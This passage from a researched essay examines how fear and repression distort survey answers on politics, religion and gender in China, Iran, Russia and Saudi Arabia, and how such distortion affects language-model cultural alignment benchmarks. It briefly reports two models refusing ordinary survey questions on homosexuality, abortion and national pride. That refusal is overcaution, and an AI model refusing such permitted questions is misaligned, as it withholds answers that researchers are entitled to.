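Later surveys have asked about terms for ending the war. Riddle's *Russians want peace but on their own terms* describes a July 2025 online experiment in which 3,600 Russians chose between continuing the "special military operation" and starting talks under randomly varied conditions. The experiment can show which terms make talks more attractive, but it does not compare open answers with secret ones, so it provides no new estimate of preference falsification.

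### Estimates for China

The two figures for Xi's support that Truex reports, about 95 per cent and 65 to 70 per cent, come from two online surveys that researchers at the University of Southern California ran in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The researchers asked every question both directly and as a list experiment.

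Other ratings also dropped. When asked directly in June, 91 per cent of respondents agreed that the government works for the people, compared with roughly 65 per cent on the list. Agreement that China's system of government is best fell from about 86 per cent when asked directly to just over 50 per cent on the list. Of those who said directly that they would not join a protest against the government, 8 per cent gave fear of the consequences as the reason. On the list, nearly 40 per cent of respondents said that fear kept them away. The published article gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another.

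The ethnic pattern also reversed. In direct questions, members of the Han majority were less likely than minorities to say that they supported Xi. In the list experiments, Han support for him was about 20 points higher than minority support. The researchers conclude that minorities, whom the state represses more, hide their opposition more. If so, a direct survey that reached enough Tibetans and Uyghurs could report even higher support for Xi. The size of the reversal is uncertain, though. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points. The difference in support for Xi is about that large and one of the two groups is small, although the difference did appear in both surveys.

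Other researchers have found much smaller gaps:

| Fieldwork | Question | Asked directly (per cent) | List estimate (per cent) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, face to face | Trust in central government | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| 2018, online | Trust in central government | 90 | 77 | 14 |
| 2018, online | Trust in local government | 72 | 67 | 5 |
| 2018, online | Ending the president's term limit | 60 | 37 | 23 |
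| 2020, online | Support for Xi | about 95 | 65–70 | 25–30 |
| 2020, online | China's system is best | 86 | just over 50 | about 35 |

The figures for 2012–13 come from the political scientist Wenfang Tang, who put a list experiment inside the Chinese round of the World Values Survey. This makes his study the most direct test of the data that developers use, and some later researchers count his four-point gap as no falsification. The small gap may mean that people answered the survey honestly, or that his list did not protect them. Some of its items were facts that an outsider could check, such as whether the respondent went to a sports match every week. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also reported that people count the items on their fingers. A respondent who thinks the interviewer can work out her answer will give the same false answer on the list as in the direct question, which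 closes the gap between the two results.

The figures for 2018 come from Nicholson and Huang, who surveyed 1,602 people online shortly after China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Their respondents exaggerated most about the newest and most delicate question and least about local government, which Chinese people criticise fairly freely. One would expect this order if fear caused the exaggeration. The list estimate of support for abolishing the term limit was below half, but too imprecise to establish that only a minority approved. The table leaves out people who answered "neither support nor oppose" when asked directly, about 44 per cent of whom supported the change according to the list estimate.

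Nicholson and Huang also looked for a motive other than fear. They used a short personality scale to measure self-monitoring, which is how much a person adjusts her behaviour to make a good impression. High scorers exaggerated their trust in the central government more than low scorers did, but scores made no difference to what people said about local government or the term limit. Some of the exaggerated trust in the central government therefore seems to come from a desire to make a good impression.

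Nicholson and Huang report that, in two more online studies, Robinson and Tannenberg found a 25-point gap in confidence in the central government, and Li, Shi and Zhu found a 28-point gap in trust in national leaders. Neither team weighted its sample, and people who take online surveys in China are younger and better educated than the public. Timing may also matter, since Tang did his fieldwork around the time Xi came to power, and Nicholson and Huang suggest that the question has become more sensitive since then.

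The Castro results suggest that Chinese respondents may also undercount. The article on the 2020 surveys reports no placebo list to test this, and a gap of 14 to 31 points for a Chinese equivalent of Castro would explain between half and all of the missing support for Xi. But undercounting cannot explain the answers about protest, because it lowers every list estimate, and the share of people who admitted to fear was about 30 points higher on the list than in direct questioning.

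Random answering is a more serious alternative explanation, because it pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent, and all the 2020 results moved in that direction. But arithmetic suggests that it cannot explain the whole gap. Without any falsification, more than half of the respondents would have had to answer at random to lower support for Xi from 94 to 70 per cent, and about three-quarters to produce the answers about protest. The researchers had also discarded the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and their results barely changed when they removed others who seemed inattentive. The 2020 surveys are therefore good evidence that many people in China hide criticism of the government, but weaker evidence that the gap is as large as 25 or 30 points.

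Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017, published or not, and compared 264 of them with direct questions. In 21 experiments on support for authoritarian governments and leaders, people overstated their support by 14 points on average. The real bias varies widely between settings, with the middle half falling between 4 and 24 points. In 13 further experiments, where the researchers expected people to conceal opposition, the average gap was 8 points.

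Undercounting would push these two averages in opposite directions, making support look more exaggerated than it is and hiding some of the concealed opposition. If both averages reflected the same levels of fear and undercounting, they would imply a true bias of 11 points and an undercount of 3. This estimate is rough because the experiments took place in different countries and used different questions. Blair and colleagues report that 160 of the 166 lists they could check passed a standard test for design effects, but this is limited reassurance because the usual diagnostics missed the undercounting in Russia, which only the placebo lists revealed.

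For China, direct questions probably overstate support for the central leadership by at least ten points, and possibly by nearly thirty. Still, in each of these experiments that gives a figure for the central government or Xi, the list estimate was well above half. Support for particular decisions, such as ending the term limit, may be much weaker than it looks.

### Refusals, inconsistent answers and reaction times

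List experiments need new surveys, which are increasingly hard to run in China and Russia. Some researchers have instead looked for signs of falsification in existing data.

The simplest sign of self-censorship is item nonresponse, which means answering "don't know" or declining to answer. Two political scientists used the World Values Survey to build an index of self-censorship. They took the share of people who did not answer three questions about confidence in the government, democracy and human rights, and subtracted the share who did not answer three harmless questions, such as how satisfied they were with their lives, to allow for people who find surveys difficult in general. The index averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies, a very small difference. China scored among the highest in three successive rounds, while Singapore, Thailand and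 Zimbabwe scored about the same as democracies. The researchers took these results as a reason to doubt that people in most authoritarian countries are pretending.

A later critic argued that the index fails where fear is greatest. His model has a five-point scale, from 1 for the harshest criticism to 5 for full support, with "don't know" in the middle at 3. A respondent's answer is a weighted average of her real opinion and the answer the government wants. A harsh critic of the government has a real opinion of 1, and the government wants a 5. If honesty matters five times as much to her as fear, the average is 1.7 and she gives the nearest answer, mild criticism. If the two matter equally, the average is 3 and she says "don't know". If fear matters twice as much, the average is 3.7 and she expresses mild support. As repression increases, refusals to give an opinion therefore rise at first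 and then fall, because the people who used to refuse start to praise the government.

He simulated 2,000 countries with identical private opinions and different levels of repression. A free country and a harshly repressive one could have the same score on the index. In both, 42 per cent of people were privately critical, but in the repressive country nobody said so. This result depends on where he placed "don't know". He acknowledges that refusals could still be a useful signal if a government punishes open criticism and ignores silence. Real data give his argument some support. In the World Values Survey's sample from Uzbekistan, fewer than 3 per cent said they lacked confidence in the government and fewer than 2 per cent failed to answer. In Pakistan in 2001, many people did not answer, but over half of the respondents openly criticised the government.

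People also refuse questions that they do not understand. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compared four earlier studies of China and found that poorer, rural and less educated people were more likely to refuse political questions, while richer, urban and better educated people were more likely to give false answers. A researcher who treated refusals as a sign of falsification would therefore misidentify the groups most likely to falsify.

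In September 2006, while the Chinese General Social Survey was interviewing residents of Shanghai, the Communist Party unexpectedly dismissed the city's leader, Chen Liangyu. State media reported a corruption case, while foreign media described a purge of a man loyal to the previous national leader. In a 2016 study, Jiang and Yang used the dismissal as a natural experiment, comparing residents interviewed before and after it. Those interviewed afterwards tended to answer direct questions about supporting the government differently from indirect ones.

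Baik and Shen (2025) reanalysed the same survey in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*. They calculate that the share of respondents who agreed that it is always correct to follow the government rose from 67 per cent before the purge to 83 per cent after it. Answers to an unrelated question about companies and profit did not change. Some residents may have sincerely thought better of a government that removed a corrupt official, but other answers suggest that this does not explain the whole rise. After the purge, a group of respondents appeared who agreed that one should always follow the government, or gave no answer, but disapproved of its influence over the courts or doubted its honesty about corruption.

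Baik and Shen found this group with latent profile analysis, which sorts people by their pattern of answers. They reason that sincere supporters will sound loyal throughout, candid critics will sound critical throughout, and people who falsify will sound loyal on dangerous questions and critical on safer ones. The technique therefore also suggests which questions respondents consider dangerous, which other researchers have had to guess. In a simulated survey of 1,000 people, it classified 955 correctly.

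Of the 119 Shanghai residents interviewed before the purge, the study classed 63 per cent as supporters and 37 per cent as critics. Of the 281 interviewed afterwards, it classed 65 per cent as supporters, 6 per cent as candid critics and 29 per cent as probable falsifiers. The share of supporters hardly changed, and most of the open critics seem to have begun hiding their criticism on some questions. These samples are small, and the three categories combine several finer groups. The paper also warns that the method counts consistent liars as supporters and mistakes honest people with mixed opinions for liars. The 65 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit on sincere support than a measurement of it.

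Psychologists use reaction times to measure attitudes that people will not or cannot report. In a single-target implicit association test, a person sorts a word such as "government" together with good words and then with bad ones, while a computer times her responses. A faster response with good words suggests a favourable attitude, though even a perfect test would measure an automatic reaction rather than a private preference. Researchers have used such tests in China, but the University of Southern California team objects that anyone who worries about online surveillance will worry about this test too. They add that a person who has learned to fear the government may quickly pair it with "good" out of habit.

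### When some groups exaggerate more than others

Overstated support distorts comparisons between groups when some groups exaggerate more than others. Suppose that half of all villagers trust their local officials, whether or not they have a pension. If villagers with pensions exaggerate by 20 points and the rest by 10, pensions will appear to raise trust by 10 points even though they have no effect. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the error would cancel out in comparisons between groups, and a researcher could correct the overall level of support by subtracting a constant.

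Li and colleagues looked for errors like this in research on China, where many scholars think the government earned public trust by expanding health insurance and pensions. They used two large face-to-face surveys. Interviewers in the 2014 survey asked people directly how much they trusted county or district officials. The 2015 survey included a list experiment that added those officials to a list of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. The researchers kept only the 74 prefectures, a level of government below the province, that both surveys covered, which left 14,368 people in the first survey and 12,156 in the second. Measured trust was 37.8 per cent with the direct question and 23.4 per cent with the list experiment.

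In the direct answers, people with health insurance, a pension or a place in the new rural pension scheme trusted officials more than people without these benefits did, as earlier studies had found. On the list, the relationship disappeared for all three. The estimate for health insurance was negative, although that could be due to chance. The list also showed that people with higher household incomes clearly trusted local officials less. The researchers also reanalysed Nicholson and Huang's data. In the direct answers, people who held Confucian values trusted the central government more, but the lists showed no clear link. Anyone who used the direct answers to study how Chinese values relate to each other would have found a connection that may exist only in what people say openly.

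The problem also occurs outside China and on questions unrelated to government. Using list experiment data from Sri Lanka, Li and colleagues found that Tamils with ties to rebel groups were more likely to have suffered sexual violence during the civil war. Answers to direct questions showed no such link.

There are reasons for caution about the Chinese results. The direct question and the list came from different surveys, a year apart, and the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10, which the team split at 6 to separate trust from distrust. The bigger problem is that when the team compared the two surveys group by group, people overstated their trust by similar amounts in every group except the poorest fifth, who did not overstate it. Equal exaggeration should not distort comparisons between groups. The differences in exaggeration that produced the false relationships may be too small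 to detect in such noisy data, or may lie in combinations of age, income and residence that a simple breakdown misses.

Li and colleagues also tested whether statistical methods could correct for distorted answers to direct questions. Three methods worked fairly well for the rural pension scheme: following the same people over time, comparing counties that introduced the scheme at different times, and comparing people just above and just below the qualifying age of 60. All three gave estimates close to zero, as the list experiment did. Following the same people helps because someone who always exaggerates by the same amount does not appear to change. Matching similar people with and without pensions did not help, nor did filling in missing answers statistically. The successful methods also remove ordinary differences between people who receive pensions and people who do not, so their agreement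 with the list experiment does not prove that falsification caused the original error. They also require repeated interviews or a sudden change in policy, and a survey that questions a new sample every few years seldom provides either.

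## Which answers on religion, gender and politics are open to distortion

The list experiments in Russia and China mostly measured approval of rulers, whereas a value profile consists largely of questions about God, children, sex, trust and the nation. We can infer little about Chinese respondents' answers on abortion from how much they exaggerate their support for the central leadership, because different people might punish an unwelcome answer on each topic. For some questions, nobody would punish an unwelcome answer.

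### The ten questions behind the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to place language models on it alongside countries. The table below shortens the questions as reproduced by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. The last two columns are judgements based on the wording and on local laws and customs, not measurements.

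| Question | Answer that could cause trouble | Who might punish it |
|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? | "Not at all" in Iran or Egypt; "very" for a Communist Party member in China | State, family, community |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Not proud | State, community |
| Would more respect for authority be good or bad? | Bad | State or family, mildly |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | None stands out | Almost no one |
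| Is abortion justifiable? | Yes, in religious societies | Family, community |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Yes, where law or custom condemns it | State, family, community |
| Have you signed a petition, or might you? | Have done, or might | State |
| Which national aims matter most? | Free speech, more say in government | State |
| Can most people be trusted? | Neither answer | No one |
| How happy are you? | Unhappy, if relatives are listening | Almost no one |

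Repression can also shape an honest answer. An Iranian who says she would never sign a petition may be telling the truth, because she knows she could be punished for signing one. Her answer still moves Iran towards the survival end of the map.

When asked about national aims, a nervous respondent can put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a greater say in government without seeming odd. The survey classifies anyone who makes those two choices as a materialist. The large share of materialists in China may therefore reflect memories of poverty, caution in front of an interviewer, or both.

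For the question about children, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list of ten or eleven. The map uses four of the listed qualities: independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. A mother can leave out religious faith without rejecting it, simply because she preferred qualities such as good manners and hard work. This gives her some of the protection that a list experiment would. If nearly everyone in a country called God very important but few chose religious faith for their children, the answers about God would be worth checking for falsification.

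People in different countries may misreport their views on homosexuality in opposite directions. Iranian law punishes sex between men, in some cases with death, and a man who tells a stranger that homosexuality is justifiable may worry about what the stranger will think of him. A man in Amsterdam who disapproves of homosexuality has reason to worry about what his colleagues would think. If both give the safer answer, the survey exaggerates the difference in opinion between the two countries. The World Values Survey records whether each interview took place in private, so researchers could compare people who answered alone with those whose relatives were in the room, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

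Records of punishment are a poor guide to which answers are risky. In *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, Titova, Canen and colleagues model a government that can hide its repression and activists who may stay quiet because they expect it. Concealment and silence both reduce the number of recorded cases. In their estimates for Russia, visible repression rose between 2020 and 2025, but total repression was close to the top of their scale throughout. Their model concerns activists, but the same reasoning applies to surveys. If no Egyptian has got into trouble for telling an interviewer that God is unimportant, that may be because hardly anyone says so.

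### Religion in Iran

Iran's census counts 99.5 per cent of the population as Muslim, according to The Conversation's *Iran's secular shift*. In June 2020, the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, surveyed Iranians anonymously online about religion. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (Maleki and Tamimi Arab, 2020) reports that only 32 per cent identified as Shi'ite Muslims and 5 per cent as Sunni Muslims. GAMAAN's table of results lists another 3 per cent who chose Sufi mysticism, 22 per cent "none", 9 per cent atheist, 8 per cent Zoroastrian, 7 per cent spiritual and 6 per cent agnostic.

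Most respondents who did not identify as Muslims were not atheists. About 78 per cent of all respondents believed in God, but only 37 per cent believed in life after death. About 60 per cent said they did not pray, and 47 per cent said they had stopped being religious. The survey also found that 72 per cent opposed the law that makes women wear the hijab in public.

GAMAAN says that telephone and face-to-face surveys show far less religious diversity. The World Values Survey also covered Iran in 2020, with 1,499 respondents in its data file. Its sampling rules are meant to give every adult a chance of selection. But its instructions require interviewers to tell respondents their own full name and the name of the local organisation doing the survey. An interviewer who visits someone's home also knows the address, so an Iranian who has left Islam might reasonably keep quiet about it.

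GAMAAN's respondents had much better protection, but they chose themselves. The researchers spread the link through Telegram, Instagram, WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook, and people passed it on. More than 50,000 took part, about 90 per cent of them in Iran. After removing careless and contradictory forms, people outside Iran and anyone under 20, the researchers had 39,981 respondents, who looked very unlike the country's literate adults:

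| Group | GAMAAN's respondents (per cent) | Literate Iranians over 19 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 31.9 | 47 |
| Aged 50 or over | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| With higher education | 85.4 | 27.7 |
| In rural areas | 3.5 | 21.2 |
| In Tehran province | 40.7 | 19.1 |

Maleki and Tamimi Arab corrected for this by weighting. To adjust for education alone, they had to count each person without a degree about fifteen times as much as each graduate, so fewer than 6,000 people represented almost three-quarters of the target population. After all the weighting, the sample was only as informative as a random sample of 1,911 people.

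The main objection is that a self-selected online sample overstates secularism, and weighting may not correct this. A sceptical village shopkeeper who fills in the form is counted as representing a devout one who ignores the link. Maleki and Tamimi Arab acknowledge that such surveys tend to attract people who care about the topic and people who think like the organisers. One funder, who also worked on the survey, co-founded a centre for human rights in Iran. To counter the problem, Maleki and Tamimi Arab also circulated the link through pro-government Shi'ite networks and weighted the answers by people's votes in the 2017 presidential election. Voting is a sensible proxy for political opinions but a less direct one for religious belief.

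About 40 per cent of the weighted sample identified as Shi'ite, Sunni or Sufi. If the true figure among literate adults were 60 per cent, self-selection could explain the gap only if non-Muslims were a little over twice as likely to take part as Muslims with the same background and voting record. For a true figure of 80 per cent, they would have to be six times as likely, and for 95 per cent, 28 times. For a survey on religion that spread through social media, a factor of two is easy to believe and six is possible, but 28 is much harder to accept. The survey left out illiterate adults, but even if all of them were Muslims, the Muslim share among all adults would rise only from 40 to 49 per cent.

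Later surveys do not settle the matter. *The secular-religious divide in Iran*, by Maleki and Tamimi Arab, combines the 2020 survey with two more from December 2022 and July 2023, the largest with over 150,000 respondents in Iran. The researchers also recruited through satellite television and VPNs, which people use to get round internet censorship. If Iranians who use these are less devout than other Iranians, a larger sample does not make the results more representative.

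Anonymous answers can also be insincere or misleading. GAMAAN's 8 per cent would amount to about 3.6 million adult Zoroastrians, many times the usual estimates for the whole world. Zoroastrianism was Iran's main religion before Islam, so some people may have chosen it out of national feeling or to annoy the clergy. Wording also affects answers. GAMAAN asked which option was closest to the respondent's "beliefs and faith", whereas the World Values Survey records a religious denomination, so an unbeliever from a Muslim family could honestly answer "none" to the first and "Muslim" to the second. Lebanon's civil registry lists 18 options for a citizen's sect, none of them "non-religious", according to the German broadcaster DW.

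Neither the census nor GAMAAN's survey therefore gives a reliable figure for private belief, though the census figure is almost certainly much too high. Models can nonetheless score very well on Iran. When Daryani and colleagues had four leading models estimate answers to the map's questions for 40 countries, the average distance between the models' estimates and a country's surveyed position was smallest for Iran.

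### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

None of the map's ten questions is about women's place in society, but broader value profiles often cover it. People may be more candid about this topic in a survey than with their friends. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work.

In October 2017, researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew half of his group. The men answered anonymously on their own phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87 per cent agreed. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a $20 prize for the best guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

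The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Nearly all of the increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the team telephoned the men and reached most of them:

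| Outcome three to five months later | Not shown the true figure (per cent) | Shown the true figure (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8 | 16.2 |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65 | 76 |
| Average guess at neighbours' support for women working | 44 | 57 |

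The difference in employment could be due to chance, and all of these figures come from what husbands said. The researchers found a similar effect in work with a survey company that was hiring women. The company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of those who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18 per cent chose the malls. Hearing how many young husbands supported women working raised this share by 15 percentage points.

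To test whether the men were telling researchers what they wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 young married men across the country. When asked directly, 82 per cent supported women working outside the home, and a list experiment put support at 80 per cent. List experiments tend to undercount, so a gap this small is no sign of falsification. Yet 92 per cent of the men underestimated the support of others. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged others' support the most.

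A model fitted to the anonymous survey would therefore be close to what these men privately thought, while one that learned from their conversations might not be. But the survey question was undemanding, because a man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife didn't. Only 4 per cent of the men in the national sample had a wife who worked outside the home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later study at King Saud University, found that students also underestimated support for women working, but questions about the effects on the family produced markedly different patterns. An accurate answer on women's work doesn't show that answers to other questions about gender are accurate.

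### Questions that surveys leave out

The survey can also have no answer at all. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, nine lacked usable answers to at least one part of the map's questionnaire in at least one round since 1999:

| Country or territory | What is missing in at least one round |
|---|---|
| China | God, religious faith in children, petitions |
| Egypt | God, abortion, homosexuality |
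| Iran | Petitions |
| Iraq | God, determination in children, respect for authority, homosexuality, petitions |
| Turkey | Abortion, homosexuality |
| Morocco | Homosexuality |
| Singapore | Petitions |
| Hong Kong | National aims, petitions |
| Peru | Abortion, national pride, homosexuality |

The study labels these gaps structural, which suggests that interviewers did not ask the questions, not that many people refused to answer. Sixteen of the 21 gaps concern homosexuality, petitions, God or abortion. No country lacks answers on happiness or trust, the safest questions on the list. Daryani and colleagues observe that the gaps cluster on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. But fear of the state can hardly explain why Peru has no usable answers on national pride.

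A question missing from one round may appear in a later one. China's 2018 data includes the importance of God and respondents' religious denomination. In Iran, the 2020 questionnaire included homosexuality, and the question on petitions is the only gap since 1999. Iran's profile therefore looks more complete than Egypt's, but its problems may lie in the answers people gave rather than in missing questions.

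The standard wording has changed little. Between 1999 and 2023, "quite happy" became "rather happy" and the list of children's qualities gained a card, and both changes applied everywhere. The local team decides much else about the survey. Its interviewers must name their organisation at the door, so it can work only if the state tolerates the survey. If the team expects one question to endanger the several hundred others, it has a strong reason to drop that question. GAMAAN could ask Iranians about atheism and the hijab because it ran its survey from abroad, but this meant relying on a self-selected sample.

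Whole regions can also disappear from a survey. According to Pew Research Center, the Chinese General Social Survey covered every mainland province in 2010. It left out Tibet from 2012 and Xinjiang from 2013, and by 2021 it covered only 19 of the 31 provinces, where 70 per cent of adults lived. The missing provinces in 2021 included Shanghai and Guangdong, so ethnic tension cannot be the only reason. Missing answers can also have mundane causes. Pew Research Center explains that religious affiliation was missing for about 10 per cent of people in a 2016 Chinese survey, mainly because relatives could answer factual questions for someone who was out, but not questions of this kind.

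If a survey omits a question in a country, there is no answer to distort, but users of the data must decide how to handle the gap. Daryani and colleagues score each country on the questions for which it has data and warn that the result is less precise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, keep only the 88 countries with complete answers, compared with 107 in the 2023 study of cultural bias. Most of the difference comes from gaps in European data, so their stricter rule does not mainly exclude repressive states. Other users have a language model estimate the missing answers.

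Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models and could not place two of them on the map because those two refused some of the questions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every phrasing, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride.

### What a distorted answer does to a country's profile

Pressure affects answers to some questions and barely affects others, so a country's profile is only partly reliable. Daryani and colleagues' scoring makes it possible to calculate how much one distorted answer shifts a country's score. They convert each answer to standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, then average eight components for the vertical scale and five for the horizontal one. In these units, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map.

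Suppose people in a strict religious state rate the importance of God at 9 out of 10 on average, but would say 6 if nobody could punish them. One standard deviation on this question is 3.06 points, so the error is 0.98 standard deviations. This error is divided among eight components, so it moves the country's score 0.12 towards traditional values. If fear also raises the share who choose religious faith for their children by 30 percentage points, the total error is 0.20, half the average country's distance from the centre. The country's answers on trust and happiness, which belong to the horizontal scale, could still be accurate.

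Errors in different answers can also cancel out on the map. In a country whose government discourages religion and demands patriotism, people might understate the importance of God by one point and overstate their national pride by 0.3 on its four-point scale. The first error would move the country 0.04 towards secular values, and the second would move it back 0.05. The country's position would be almost exactly right, but a model trained to match the separate answers would learn both errors.

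## How repression changes what people privately value

Kuran's account of falsification assumes that people who give false answers still know what they honestly prefer, as the schoolteacher does when she overstates her confidence in the government. Her pupils have read the same textbook but lack her years of experience to compare it with. If they tell an interviewer that they trust the government, they may mean it, and a list experiment would then detect no falsification.

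On this rival account, a state that controls schools, news and discussion shapes the preference itself. Kuran accepts a good deal of it.

### What people cannot learn from one another

Nobody can investigate every public question, so people take most of their political beliefs from what others say, and they often treat a belief's popularity as a sign that it is true. Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that preference falsification distorts what people learn this way. Someone who hides her opinion usually has to hide her reasons too, since mentioning them would give her away. If a doctor knows that her hospital fakes its figures but praises the health service in public, her neighbours learn neither her real opinion nor the facts behind it, and they form their private opinions without that information.

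Kuran describes how, over the long term, "unthinkable" ideas, which people have but dare not voice, become "unthought" and no longer occur to them. The first generation under a repressive government remembers the objections to it, but their children rarely hear those objections and their grandchildren may never hear them. By then, much of the support for the government may be sincere. One of his main examples is the Indian caste system. He argues that penalties for questioning it kept people silent, and that this silence made alternatives hard to imagine.

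Repression should change private values least where people can check the facts for themselves. A shopper can see that the shelves are empty even without a free press, but she has to rely on other people to judge whether shops abroad are fuller or whether a different government would keep her local shops stocked.

### Adaptive preferences

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a related process. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. It no longer wants them, so it isn't lying. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, a sincere preference formed by adjusting to restricted options or information. In Elster's version, people adjust without noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning. For example, someone who prefers the city after trying both city and country life has learned something, but her preference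 would be adaptive if she preferred whichever one she was stuck in.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He cites a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any widows did, although widows were among the most deprived in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to see their condition as a wrong. Both conclude that reported satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live, and that governments should also look at what people are able to do and be.

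Political repression restricts both people's options and their information, so it may well change what they privately value. A man who expects never to vote in a free election may stop caring about elections, and he would say so truthfully in any survey.

The main philosophical objection is that calling a preference adaptive can disrespect the person who holds it. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil in public. They complain about the discomfort and the limits on their schooling, but they also value the standing that veiling gives them. Narayan thinks the women are bargaining with their circumstances fairly clear-sightedly, and that outsiders who see them as dupes have not listened. People have similarly dismissed disabled people's contentment as adaptation. Circumstances also shape everyone's preferences, so that a Norwegian's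 attachment to elections, for example, owes a great deal to Norwegian schools.

Serene Khader, another philosopher, responds with a narrower definition. She considers a preference suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, they formed it in bad conditions, and they might well give it up if they could examine it in better ones. She treats the label as a reason to talk to the person, not as permission to overrule them.

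The objection matters for surveys too. If a Chinese respondent ranks order above free speech, one critic can say that he is lying and another that he has adapted to repression. Neither allows that he may simply hold that view. Both claims need evidence about the particular preference.

### What should happen when fear is lifted

Hidden and formed preferences should behave differently once a government stops punishing dissent. Suppose that 90 per cent of a country's people openly support one-party rule and that 70 per cent support it when they answer in secret. Suppose also that only 50 per cent would support it after a generation of free schools and newspapers. (All three figures are invented.) Let O be open support, S secret support and L the long-run figure. The total distortion is then

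O − L = (O − S) + (S − L) = 20 + 20 = 40 points.

Suppose the government now credibly promises to leave critics alone and changes nothing else. The first 20 points should disappear as soon as people believe the promise, because they come from people who already disagree and only have to say so. The other 20 should remain at first, because they come from people who would have to come across new information and change their minds. Some never will, so part of the change has to wait until younger people replace them.

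| Observation | If people hide their preferences | If repression formed their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Open and secret answers under repression | Differ | Agree |
| Open answers just after punishment ends | Change sharply | Hardly change |
| Secret answers just after punishment ends | Stay the same | Hardly change |
| Both kinds of answer over the following decades | Stay near the new level | Drift as people learn and generations change |

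A list experiment removes a person's fear of giving one honest answer, but it doesn't change their schooling or the newspapers they read. It can therefore measure O − S but not S − L. O − S can be zero even if the state has thoroughly shaped the population's views.

Real events don't fit the table neatly. People who hid their views may wait for others to speak first, which delays a cascade, and a new government may punish people who express the old opinions. Fear, newspapers, textbooks and the economy also tend to change at about the same time, so the most useful studies are of cases where only one of them changed.

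### New textbooks and uncensored news

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new high school politics textbooks in different provinces in different years, so students could study quite different material from those who had entered the same school a year earlier. The education ministry said that schooling should "form in students a correct worldview". The new books added sections on the government's respect for the rule of law and on "orderly" political participation under the Party's leadership, and compared state-owned companies to the pillars that hold up a skyscraper.

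For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared students from the same province who had used the old and new textbooks, and adjusted for differences between year groups that also appeared where the textbooks had not changed. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were warier of free markets. These shifts were about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move the median student to the 54th or 58th percentile. The share who rated their trust in local government at four out of five rose by almost 12 percentage points.

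Several findings suggest that the textbooks changed what students thought and not only what they said. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the students answered privately online and used the whole range of the scales, with 65 per cent giving local government three or less out of five. The effect was no different among cautious students, who had more reason to watch their words. The textbooks' failures are stronger evidence. The books also promoted environmental protection and a shared multi-ethnic identity, but views on identity did not detectably change, and support for protecting the environment fell if anything. Students who were reciting the books would presumably have recited those chapters too. Students who had used the new books were also less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which officials had no obvious reason to reward.

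Still, the researchers did not run a list experiment on these questions, so students may have reported some of the added trust out of caution. Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates, already an unusual group, took part. When the team later persuaded 347 students who had ignored the first survey to fill it in on paper, the effects were in the same direction for eight of twelve groups of questions. The results were quite different on whether ordinary people are good judges of their leaders.

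News is harder to study than textbooks because people choose what to read. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and randomly gave some of them 18 months' free use of software that gets past the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. Some of these students were also encouraged for four months with newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes worth $2.50 each, with answers on the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*. Another group received the newsletters and quizzes without the software, to check whether the encouragement alone changed students' survey answers.

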